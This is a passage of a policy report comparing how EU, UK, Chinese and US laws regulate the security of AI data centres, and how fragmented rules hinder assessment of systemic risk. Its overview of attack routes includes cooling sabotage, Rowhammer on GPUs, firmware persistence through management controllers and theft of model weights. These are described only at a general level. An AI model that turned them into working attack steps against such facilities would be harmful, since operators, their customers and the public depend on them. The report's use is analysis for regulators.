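# Fragmented regulation of AI infrastructure security, and how shared frameworks could help regulators assess systemic risk

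## AI compute, its security and the meaning of regulatory fragmentation

An AI data centre houses specialised computers on which companies train AI models and run them for users. The chips, networks, storage and buildings together make up AI compute. The operator is the company that runs the facility or rents out its computing power, and its customers range from AI developers to banks and hospitals. Each customer brings the security rules of its own country and sector, so one facility can fall under many sets of rules that different authorities wrote for different purposes. This overlap costs operators and customers money, and it can leave each regulator with only a partial view of a facility that many organisations depend on.

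### The parts of an AI data centre

The building provides power, cooling and physical protection. An attacker could halt the service without breaking into a server, because the chips cannot run for long without cooling. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists attacks on power and cooling systems among the ways to shut down a data centre (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

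Data centres house racks of servers containing accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out many calculations at once. Operators often share accelerators among customers, sometimes splitting a single chip, to keep them busy. If the system does not properly clear a chip's memory when one customer's task ends, the next customer may be able to read the data left there. Accelerators can also be sabotaged. Guo and Tomlinson cite research on "Rowhammer" attacks, which corrupt data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. On GPUs, such attacks can make an AI model much less accurate.

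Fast networks connect the accelerators within each rack and the racks to one another, so tens of thousands of chips can work as a single machine. Some training runs now span several sites, and an attacker may try to intercept the traffic between them. Tight coupling between chips also makes a run fragile, because one failed server can stop a job that takes weeks. At this scale, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and some defective chips return wrong results without warning. Operators could therefore mistake sabotage for an ordinary fault, at least for a while.

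The storage systems hold the training data and the model weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts, the weights of a leading model can represent hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, and a thief could easily use them. The files run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and an operator can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves the site. Without the weights, an intruder can still corrupt the training data, and an outsider can send a model huge numbers of queries and train a cheaper imitation on the answers.

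The management plane is the set of separate systems and networks that staff use to configure, update and restart the machines. Each server has a small processor, the baseboard management controller, which works independently of the operating system and can change the server's firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware. Malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. An intruder who controls the management plane can therefore pursue any of the aims above, and IAPS also names the management network as a possible route for moving stolen weights out.

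### Operators, model owners, customers and regulators

Suppose a hospital sends patient records to an AI model. An AI developer owns the model, and both the records and the model's weights sit on machines that belong to an operator. The hospital has to trust both companies to keep its records private. The developer has to trust the operator's staff and equipment with the weights, its most valuable asset. The operator has to process other parties' code and data, some of which could be malicious. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma".

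Confidential computing reduces the customer's need to trust the operator by keeping data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, so that the operator cannot read it. The customer must still rely on the chip. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. This judgement rests more on expert opinion than on test results. Manufacturers keep their designs private, which makes the hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

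According to the Office of the National Cyber Director's *Request for Information on Cyber Regulatory Harmonization* (2023), US regulators have typically supervised cloud providers only indirectly. They have placed duties on the banks or utilities in their own sector, which pass those duties on to the provider by contract. The regulator then depends on what those firms know, which may be little. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, points out that organisations lose sight of how the underlying technology works and fails when they move to the cloud. Operators also have to trust regulators with security details that would be useful to an attacker.

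The usual case for regulation here is economic. IAPS expects companies to spend too little on protection because some of the harm from a breach falls on national security and other firms rather than on the company breached. But government involvement does not guarantee safety, since foreign states frequently break into high-security government systems too.

### Four forms of regulatory fragmentation

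The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term "regulatory fragmentation" for cases where the rules for much the same activity, service or risk vary between countries or sectors, and sometimes contradict each other. The rules may differ in whom they cover, how they define terms, what they require, how quickly firms must act or what counts as proof of compliance. The OECD took up the subject in 2026, after a group of corporate security chiefs complained about it in an open letter. The OECD's *Towards international coherence of cybersecurity regulations* describes the burden on firms at length, and adds that fragmentation makes it harder for governments to identify systemic risks.

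Fragmentation between countries is the most familiar form. *Defragmenting international cybersecurity regulations* (Evans and Noro, 2026) points out that India requires organisations to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, while the EU's main network security law, the NIS2 directive, sets a 24-hour deadline. The paper had support from Microsoft, a large cloud operator with an interest in simpler rules, but anyone can check the deadlines in the legal texts.

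Rules also differ between sectors within a country. In the US, pipeline companies have 24 hours to report an incident, while credit unions have 72. If both rented computing power from the same operator, one attack on that operator could trigger two different reporting deadlines.

The third form of fragmentation arises between levels of government. New York's financial regulator has its own cybersecurity requirements for financial companies, and a firm operating in several states often has to comply with overlapping state and federal rules.

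Certification schemes can also differ, even where the underlying security requirements are similar. In the United States, a cloud operator can obtain approval through FedRAMP, a common programme for federal agencies, instead of undergoing a separate assessment by each agency. The EU has its own certification framework, designed for recognition among its member states. Mutual recognition between the two systems is so far mainly an intention. The OECD notes that a joint US-EU trade statement in 2025 included a commitment to negotiate mutual recognition on cybersecurity.

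Some of this divergence is justified, because governments treat cybersecurity as part of national security and hesitate to adopt foreign rules, and because a power grid faces different threats from a bank. Other differences are accidental. The OECD finds that governments often legislate in response to a major incident, each on its own schedule, and that several ministries may regulate the same matter with no clear lead. The volume of law adds to the difficulty. In the EU alone, more than 120 legislative instruments adopted or proposed since 2020 contain cybersecurity provisions.

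Countries can use the same term to mean quite different things. Wilton Park's *Taxonomy* (2026), from a British forum for policy discussions, gives the example of a reportable "incident". Such differences are a nuisance for companies, but they are a more basic problem for a regulator who wants to know whether attacks on data centres are increasing, because adding figures that count different things does not produce a meaningful total.

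### Harmonisation, mutual recognition and coherence

Governments can reduce fragmentation in several ways. One is harmonisation, which the OECD's *Why does international regulatory co‑operation matter and what is it?* defines as the adoption of joint rules across two or more jurisdictions. For example, if two countries adopted an identically worded rule that servers may run only firmware with a valid digital signature from the manufacturer, an operator could build to one design in both.

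Even under harmonised rules, enforcement may differ. An EU directive such as NIS2 applies to all 27 member states, but each has to write it into national law, and Evans and Noro report that by mid-2025 only 14 had fully done so, with varying requirements. Harmonisation also takes away some of governments' freedom to regulate, and a uniform rule may suit local conditions badly. The word can have a more modest meaning in the US, where the Office of the National Cyber Director used it for a common baseline across sectors, to which each sector's regulator could add its own requirements.

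Mutual recognition leaves the rules as they are, but one authority accepts another's assessment or certificate instead of repeating the work. Most such agreements cover only certificates that a body in one country issues after testing against the other country's rules. The operator in the firmware example would still have to meet two rules, but one assessor in its own country could check both. US officials call the equivalent arrangement between regulatory agencies "reciprocity".

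Since January 2025, Singapore and South Korea have accepted each other's cybersecurity labels for smart home devices, so manufacturers no longer need to test the same product twice. A basic Korean certificate satisfies the third level of Singapore's scheme. A smart speaker is much simpler to certify than a data centre, however, and the OECD finds that mutual recognition agreements are costly to negotiate and maintain, and work only where the rules are already similar and the regulators trust each other. Recognition is therefore least likely between the countries whose rules differ most, where operators would save the most from it.

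The OECD uses "harmonisation" for specific efforts within one country or region, and "coherence" for greater consistency and interoperability between jurisdictions. It prefers the less prescriptive term for work across borders because countries differ in their legal systems, institutions and regulatory mandates. A crosswalk, a table that shows which requirement in one rulebook corresponds to which in another, could improve coherence without any change in the law. Coherence is a modest aim, which should make it easier for governments to accept. But success is also harder to verify, because no particular degree of consistency marks the point at which rules become coherent.

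### Two meanings of systemic risk

In work on cybersecurity and finance, systemic risk refers to how one failure spreads. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, describes systemic cyber risk as the possibility that a single failure in cyberspace sets off widening, catastrophic consequences. Cloud computing makes this more plausible. The Atlantic Council uses the term "compounded dependence" to describe how a huge range of organisations rely on a few shared systems, including obscure components inside the cloud. The failure of one of these systems could bring down others.

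Damage can also spread through people's reactions. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, warns in *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) that a cyber incident could impair critical economic functions or erode confidence in the financial system. It treats poor coordination in the response as a danger in itself. Fragmented rules increase that danger because authorities that receive different information at different times will find it harder to act together.

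The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses "systemic risk" differently, applying the term to highly capable, general-purpose AI models. The European Commission explains it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. According to the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has the relevant "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models that have equivalent capabilities or impact. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act has made systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category.

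Either kind of systemic risk can exist without the other. A data centre that runs only small models for hundreds of banks and hospitals could be a serious systemic risk in the cybersecurity sense, even though none of those models comes near the AI Act's threshold. A developer could also train a model far above the threshold in a facility that nobody else uses, where a failure would disrupt only the developer. Here, "systemic risk" on its own means the risk that one failure or attack disrupts many organisations or sectors at once. References to the AI Act's category name the Act.

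### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence, of differing strength, bear on whether common rules would help. Legal texts show what operators must do, but not whether they comply. Surveys and cost estimates quantify the burden, but many of the figures come from companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and the OECD knows of no study that directly measures how fragmented cybersecurity rules affect innovation. Engineering analysis can identify a part of the data centre that existing standards overlook, but not how often attackers exploit the gap. Proposed standards show concretely what regulators could share, though usually nobody has tried them at scale. Reports on outages and attacks show how a failure spread, but cover only known incidents. Supervisory data, which regulators collect from the firms they oversee, could reveal a shared dependence before anything breaks, if firms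 report in comparable form. Earlier harmonisation is the best guide to what happens once governments adopt common rules, although most of it concerns products and services much simpler than AI compute.

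## What national and regional laws require of AI data centres

If an AI developer builds a 100-megawatt data centre to train its own models, its legal duties depend largely on where it builds. In the UK, a bill close to becoming law would cover the data centre because of its power capacity. The EU's main network security directive may not cover it. In China, the developer would have to grade its systems by how much harm an attack on them could do and file the result with the police. The United States has no general federal security law for such facilities, although several states regulate the developer.

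### EU duties on operators

The NIS2 directive covers data centre and cloud providers that have at least 50 staff, or whose turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Those with at least 250 staff, or with more than €50 million in turnover and more than €43 million on the balance sheet, count as "essential" entities. Smaller ones are generally "important" entities, which face lighter supervision.

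These thresholds apply to the company rather than the facility, and headcount is a poor guide to a data centre's importance. *Data centres*, a briefing for British MPs by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026), describes a planned £10 billion campus in northern England that could hold ten data centres and would create about 400 permanent jobs on site. If ten separate companies ran similar buildings in the EU, each with 40 staff, all would fall below the staff threshold, but the financial test would still cover them.

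Whether NIS2's rules for data centre providers cover an AI facility depends more on ownership than on size. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles of an EU law, excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. The developer in the opening example would therefore seem to fall outside these rules. It might still count as a cloud provider if it sells access to its models over the internet, because the directive counts online software services as cloud computing. The directive does not mention AI models, so national authorities and courts will have to decide whether this applies to them.

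Companies in scope must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the directive requires an "all-hazards approach", covering the physical environment as well as hacking. Article 21 lists the minimum measures, including backups, supply-chain security, encryption and access control. A separate regulation from 2024 sets more detailed requirements for cloud and data centre providers. For example, they must keep administrators' network separate from the operational network, which is directly relevant to the management plane. They must also protect their power and other utilities against failure. The regulation has no specific requirements for accelerators or model weights.

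National authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, but they normally act against important ones only after receiving evidence that they have broken the rules. The maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, and €7 million or 1.4% for important ones, whichever is higher in each case. The directive also makes senior managers responsible for approving and overseeing the security measures.

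### How NIS2 varies between member states

According to Slaughter and May, a large majority of member states had written NIS2 into national law by mid-2026, up from about half in mid-2025. These national laws can still differ, because the directive sets a minimum and governments may demand more.

Data centre and cloud operators face less of this variation than most companies. The detailed regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. Operators also answer mainly to the authority in the country of their main EU establishment, even for facilities elsewhere in the EU. A hospital group with subsidiaries in five countries could face five NIS2 supervisors, while a cloud provider serving all five subsidiaries would normally have one.

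Countries still differ in the proof of compliance they require. Belgium requires essential entities to undergo regular assessments, which they can satisfy with a certificate under either the country's own scheme or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Germany requires proof every three years only from operators of "critical facilities", a narrower group, and checks other essential entities selectively. Two operators with the same security measures could therefore give their supervisors very different amounts of evidence.

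The single-supervisor rule also has a drawback, because a country may host a large data centre without being the main supervisor of its cybersecurity. If an incident there disrupts local hospitals and banks, the host country's authorities will depend on a foreign counterpart for much of their information. NIS2 provides for mutual assistance between authorities, but assistance on request is no substitute for regular information about the facility.

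### The directive on critical entities

The Critical Entities Resilience directive deals with threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. Digital infrastructure is one of its eleven sectors, and governments had until July 2026 to identify the critical entities in each. A government considers whether an incident at a company would seriously disrupt an essential service, and there is no size threshold.

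Article 8 of this directive exempts digital infrastructure from the chapter on resilience duties, such as risk assessments and staff background checks, because NIS2 already deals with physical threats in this sector. Member states may still impose such duties under national law, so an operator's physical security obligations can differ between countries even where its cybersecurity obligations are the same. Slaughter and May give a broader account, in which the duties under the directive and NIS2 are cumulative for a data centre company that a government identifies as critical.

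Identifying a company as a critical entity still has one EU-wide effect, which is to make it an essential entity under NIS2 whatever its size. Governments can therefore bring a small operator under NIS2 if many others depend on it. However, Article 8 also removes the directive's requirement that governments consult one another about critical entities in this sector, leaving cross-border coordination to NIS2.

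### The AI Act's duty to protect models

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, regardless of who owns the computers. A recital lists theft and accidental leaks among the dangers and suggests securing the weights, servers and datasets through measures such as physical access controls.

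The AI Act's duty can therefore cover a data centre that NIS2 leaves out. If the developer in the opening example trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and offered it in the EU, it would have to protect its own data centre. The Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market even if they train them abroad, so the duty could also cover a data centre in Texas.

A developer that rents its compute has to secure machines it does not control. The law firm Slaughter and May expects developers to pass some of their obligations to operators through contracts, such as by requesting compute records or evidence that the infrastructure is resilient. Such contracts are usually confidential, so this forecast is hard to check, but it fits how financial regulators already impose requirements on cloud providers through the banks they supervise. Operators may also fall directly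 under the EU AI Act if they use AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but the EU has postponed those obligations until December 2027 at the earliest.

"Adequate" is a vague standard, but a 2025 code of practice makes it more specific. Developers who sign the code's safety and security chapter commit to defining a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outsiders, and account for the models' current and expected capabilities. Developers then choose measures to meet it.

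An appendix to the code sets out the expected measures. Developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only into memory that does not retain data. They should restrict entry to data centres to staff who need it and inspect the sites for unauthorised people and devices. They should run background checks on anyone who could gain access to the weights, and bring in outside experts to test the defences. A signatory can use different measures if they meet the same goal. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

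Signing the code is voluntary. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign is still bound by the Act and must show that it complies in another way. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026 and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

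The EU may also adopt a Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission proposed in June 2026. It would rate the cloud and AI services that public bodies buy on four levels of "sovereignty". According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the levels range from keeping infrastructure and data in the EU to excluding foreign interference from the entire software supply chain. Later legislation could make the levels binding on essential entities under NIS2. The proposal will probably take one to three years to pass, and the firm expects governments and the European Parliament to disagree, especially about the sovereignty rules.

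### The UK's bill

The UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. This status makes them a priority for government support but does not itself impose security duties on operators. The UK's 2018 network security regulations cover cloud providers but not data centres as such.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill this gap. Ministers introduced it on 12 November 2025 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). On 24 November 2026 the House of Commons considered amendments from the House of Lords, normally one of the last stages before a bill becomes law (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). In its guide *Regulating data centres*, the law firm Gowling WLG expects the duties to start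 some time after the bill becomes law, through secondary legislation, with new codes of practice to explain them. This would give operators more time to prepare.

The bill would cover data centres with a "rated IT load" (the power a site can supply to computing equipment) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site purely for its own use. In the committee debate, the government said it chose these thresholds to capture sites whose disruption could do most damage while sparing smaller operators (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Any large AI training site would be covered, since 1 megawatt powers perhaps several hundred accelerators and the UK is planning zones for data centres of more than 500 megawatts.

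Power is easy to measure, but it doesn't show who depends on a site. A small data centre could run a service that thousands of clinics use. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, tabled an amendment in the August list of amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would extend the bill to a data centre of any size if the regulator thought an incident there was likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The regulator would need information about the data centre's customers to make that judgement.

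That regulator is Ofcom, which already oversees telecommunications. The bill originally made Ofcom and a government department joint regulators, but an amendment left Ofcom in sole charge. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems and report incidents to Ofcom, and the most serious breaches could bring fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Operators would also have three months to supply details such as their address and the names of their directors, an opposition spokesman explained in the debate on *Clause 13*, published by TheyWorkForYou. Companies in other sectors under the regime have no equivalent duty. Ofcom would gain a list of the larger data centres, but it would not show which hospitals or banks would stop working if one of them failed.

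The bill has also acquired national security provisions. In August, the government proposed amendments on directions concerning particular vendors, according to the UK Parliament list. In October, it made further commitments on AI-enabled cyber risks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that these would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). This would protect sensitive reports but exclude authorities in countries such as Japan and Singapore that may supervise the same global operators.

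### China's graded protection

China's Cybersecurity Law applies to "network operators", a term that covers the owners and administrators of networks and the companies that provide services over them. The law has no size threshold, so practically every AI data centre in the country is subject to it. Operators must follow the multi-level protection scheme, which sets stricter security requirements for systems where an attack could cause more damage.

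The scheme grades systems on five levels, according to the harm that an attack or failure could cause. At level 1, an attack would harm only the rights of particular citizens or organisations. At level 3, a failure could seriously harm public order or damage national security, and at level 5 it could do exceptionally serious damage to national security. The operator proposes a level and, from level 2 upwards, must file it with the police. At level 3, a licensed assessor tests the system every year against a national standard that covers the site, network, computers and management.

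The scheme's additional requirements for cloud computing are unusually specific about shared infrastructure. The provider grades its platform separately from the systems that customers run on it, and the platform may not host any system with a higher level than its own, so a level 2 platform cannot host a bank's level 3 system. The equipment must also be in China. The hosting rule formally links the operator's security to the customer's importance, which the EU and UK laws mostly leave to general risk assessments. But the rule applies to each system separately, so a thousand level 2 customers on one platform do not automatically raise it to level 3, although their simultaneous failure might be serious.

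The authorities can impose further duties on operators of "critical information infrastructure", a category that sector regulators apply to individual companies and facilities. These operators must test their security every year and undergo a review before buying products that might affect national security.

The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a second classification, which applies to data. It requires extra protection for "important" data and the strictest protection for "core" data, which concerns national security and the most vital economic interests. Companies that process important data must regularly assess the risks and put someone in charge of its security. The law does not name model weights as a category. Whether a training dataset or a set of weights qualifies depends on catalogues that sector and regional authorities compile.

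The police administer the multi-level scheme, while the Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates cybersecurity policy and other ministries supervise their own sectors. Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law to 10 million yuan, roughly $1.4 million, for violations with the most serious consequences. The fine is small for a major cloud company, but the authorities can also suspend a business or withdraw its licence.

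### US state laws and the missing federal law

No US federal law sets general security requirements for AI compute. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, notes that even staff with access to AI data centres face no general federal requirement for background checks. Its *Securing the Stack* (2026) adds that commercial cloud services hosting federal systems must meet FedRAMP's physical security requirements. Private infrastructure companies instead follow a mixture of sector rules, state laws and voluntary guidance, few of which set minimum physical security standards for the data centres they use. Some of the federal rules that apply to operators through their customers or through export controls are strict, but whether they apply depends on who the customer is or where the chips go.

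The government has also been slow to define a highly secure AI data centre. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for standards for military and intelligence use, but according to the American Security Project, the government had not produced them by June 2026.

One federal law, the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, deals explicitly with data centre security. It set requirements for federal agencies' data centres, including protection against intrusion and power failure. Its expiry date is 30 September 2026, and *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in June that there was no sign of a replacement. The expiry creates a gap in the rules for the government's own facilities, but changes little for the private sites that train the largest models, because the Act did not generally apply to them.

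States have regulated AI developers instead. The main duties in California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a developer could comply with a modest plan if it followed the plan and described it honestly. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

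New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires published safety frameworks. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The responsible office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already has cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. The department will therefore hold information about both AI developers and some of their most sensitive customers, though the Act does not require it to map the connections between them.

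Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Auditors can check whether a developer follows its published framework, which readers cannot tell from the document alone. How much the audits help infrastructure security will depend on whether auditors can inspect the machines, including those in a data centre operator's building.

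All three laws regulate model developers. An operator that rents compute to hundreds of businesses but trains no large model of its own has no duties under them, even if its failure would stop all those businesses at once.

### The legal texts side by side

| Law | Who is covered and from what size | Security measures | Supervisor | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: NIS2 | Data centre and cloud providers with 50 staff, or turnover and balance sheet above €10 million; in-house data centres apparently excluded | Risk management against all hazards, with detailed rules for cloud and data centre providers | National authority, usually in the country of main establishment | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential entities; €7 million or 1.4% for important ones |
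| EU: Critical Entities Resilience directive | Companies that a government identifies as critical; no size threshold | Duties under NIS2; member states may add physical security rules | National authorities | As under NIS2; national law may add others |
| EU: AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk in the Act's sense, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
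| UK: Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (duties not yet in force) | Data centres from 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a company's own use | Appropriate and proportionate risk management | Ofcom | £17 million or 4% of turnover |
| China: Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law | All network operators and data processors; no size threshold | Requirements that rise with the system's level and the type of data | Police, Cyberspace Administration and sector regulators | 10 million yuan, apart from suspension or loss of licence |
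| US: federal law | No general coverage of private AI compute | Only those attached to particular customers, sectors or uses | No single supervisor | None in general |
| US: California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models, with revenue above $500 million in California and New York | Published frameworks, which in California must cover the protection of unreleased weights; annual audits in Illinois from 2028 | State authorities | $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |

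The thresholds use different units. NIS2's are based on staff numbers and finances, the UK bill's on megawatts, and the AI Act's on arithmetic operations used in training, while China grades the expected harm. No formula converts one into another, so authorities could not combine their lists of regulated companies into a single picture of the important facilities. Even the two thresholds based on training, in the AI Act and SB 53, differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to fall under the AI Act's security duty, but would not make its developer subject to SB 53.

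The laws differ less in the measures they require than in their scope. The EU, UK and Chinese laws all require operators to assess risks and protect computers and their surroundings, which suggests that common controls might be easier to agree on than a common scope. But general wording can hide disagreement. One inspector could read "appropriate and proportionate" as requiring a locked server room, and another as requiring protection against foreign intelligence services.

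The texts of these laws do not show how authorities enforce them. Under NIS2, a cloud company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1 billion, many times the largest fine in China. But if regulators never impose fines close to that maximum, it may have less effect than a small fine backed by an annual inspection. Slaughter and May report that European authorities had begun their first wave of supervision by mid-2026, concentrating on registration, incident reporting, suppliers and the accountability of senior managers. These priorities do not show how often inspectors visit data centres or what they find. In China, an annual test could be thorough or a formality. Answering these questions would require records of inspections, failed assessments and penalties.

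### Whether AI should be a critical sector in the US

Because the US has no federal law, some groups want it to treat AI as critical infrastructure. A 2024 presidential memorandum recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy and communications, and gives each a lead agency. AI data centres fall under several of these sectors but have none of their own. The American Security Project argues that, as a result, no agency is responsible for analysing the risks to them or leading the response to an attack, and wants them to become the 17th sector.

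In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a much wider sector that includes model developers, data centres, chip manufacturers and the platforms that deliver AI to users (*The Invisible Backbone*, 2026). Justice's announcement for the group, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, argues that companies' voluntary measures are not enough to protect a technology that other industries increasingly rely on.

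The report applies a four-part test from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal agency for protecting civilian infrastructure. To qualify for designation, a sector must consist of assets that provide common functions, and its disruption must be debilitating. Existing arrangements must also fail to manage its risks, and the sector must stand to benefit from the resulting coordination.

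Americans for Responsible Innovation cite the spread of AI through government and business as evidence of the danger of disruption. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64% of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Frequent use is weak evidence of dependence, however, because people may manage without a tool they use every day. More relevantly, the American Security Project counted over 440 public-sector uses of AI whose outputs are the main basis for decisions with significant effects. That count still does not show how quickly staff could return to older methods if the service failed.

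The third part of the test is the hardest to judge, because officials have rejected similar claims from other industries. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries based on biological technology), but the 2024 memorandum added neither. Officials said that space was already so embedded in other sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. ARI answers that AI has no regulator equal to its risks, and that stolen weights and poisoned training data have no parallel elsewhere. That reply is reasonable on the bioeconomy but less convincing on space, since ARI's own case rests on how deeply AI is embedded in every other sector, and officials rejected a separate space sector for the same reason.

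According to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, companies in sectors designated as critical infrastructure can receive incident support, security software and current threat intelligence from the federal government, often free of charge. ARI also wants the lead agency to identify "systemically important entities" within the sector. This part of the proposal bears most directly on systemic risk, because the agency would have to work out which companies many others depend on.

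A president cannot use a memorandum to give an agency regulatory powers that Congress has withheld. ARI separately asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines and to direct CISA to form a task force to audit AI data centres. Without such legislation, designation as a critical infrastructure sector would mainly bring coordination and incident reporting. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, which suggests that designation alone does not produce uniform supervision.

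CISA might also struggle to lead. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, favours it because it already manages eight sectors and deals with problems that cross between them. But the agency has lost about a third of its workforce under President Trump and reduced its help to infrastructure operators, according to McKay (2026), *Who’s Going to Protect America’s Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* It has also been absent from the government's most visible work on AI security. In October, Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in a new task force on the subject. A month later, experts warned in a follow-up by Geller (2026), *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. CISA may still have a role behind the scenes, but its public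 absence makes it a less obvious choice to lead a new sector.

Other departments may want to lead on AI security. Matt Hayden, a former Department of Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop he expected the choice of a leader to start a bureaucratic turf war. The Commerce and Treasury departments both have prominent roles in AI policy, and Hayden recalled that attempts to create a space sector had also struggled over who would be responsible for it. He now works for a government contractor, but he has experience of those negotiations.

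The government could add a few large operators to existing sectors, a less ambitious option than defining an AI sector. Hayden says CISA's director can do this under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026. The programme also allows CISA to convene companies quickly when a threat appears. Kolasky considers it an open question whether the programme will work better than the arrangements it replaced, which the administration scrapped in 2025.

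Some critics oppose designation because of the information sharing that its supporters value. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, argues that designation would help AI companies and federal law enforcement exchange information about US citizens. His sources told him that it would largely increase surveillance of people who criticise AI. These claims are predictions, since the designation does not yet exist, and the article relies partly on unnamed sources. The concern is still plausible, because opposition to data centres is widespread and a small number of opponents have turned to violence. The American Security Project describes attacks with homemade explosives on generators and other equipment outside data centres. Police have good reason to investigate such attacks, but a programme for sharing warnings about them could easily collect information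 on peaceful protesters too. A designation could reduce this risk by confining routine exchanges to technical details, such as malicious software and attackers' methods. The only limit that ARI's recommendations place on sharing intelligence with industry is existing law.

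## Sector and national-security rules that reach AI compute through its customers

An operator in Virginia has few general security duties under federal law, but it can take on many by contract. A bank remains legally responsible for the computing it outsources, so bank regulators specify the terms it must obtain from suppliers. An operator that wants the bank's business has to accept those terms. National-security agencies also act more directly, by restricting who may use advanced chips, invest in a data centre or gain access to its data.

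Duties can pass down through several contracts. A bank that uses an AI model over the internet usually deals with the model's developer, which rents machines from an operator. The developer needs the operator to deliver whatever the developer promised the bank, but the operator may not know that a bank is involved. According to *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, some contracts now include tables showing, for each kind of rule, what each party must do alone, what they do jointly and who helps with particular tasks. Separate clauses set out how the parties will split the costs if the rules change.

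### The terms banks must obtain under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets uniform security rules for banks, insurers and investment firms, according to EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*. It has applied since January 2025. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that DORA can indirectly affect data centre providers worldwide if they serve EU financial firms. Financial supervisors also oversee a few critical third parties directly.

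Article 30 of the law, reproduced in Advisera's *Article 30*, lists the required terms. Every contract for computing services must name the countries or regions where the service runs and the data is processed, and the operator must tell the bank before changing them. The bank must be able to recover its data if the operator goes bankrupt or the contract ends. The operator must also cooperate with the bank's regulators.

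Stricter terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important" function, such as payments. The operator must test its contingency plans and take part in the bank's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers. If the bank leaves, the operator must keep the service running for a transition period. The operator must also give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit".

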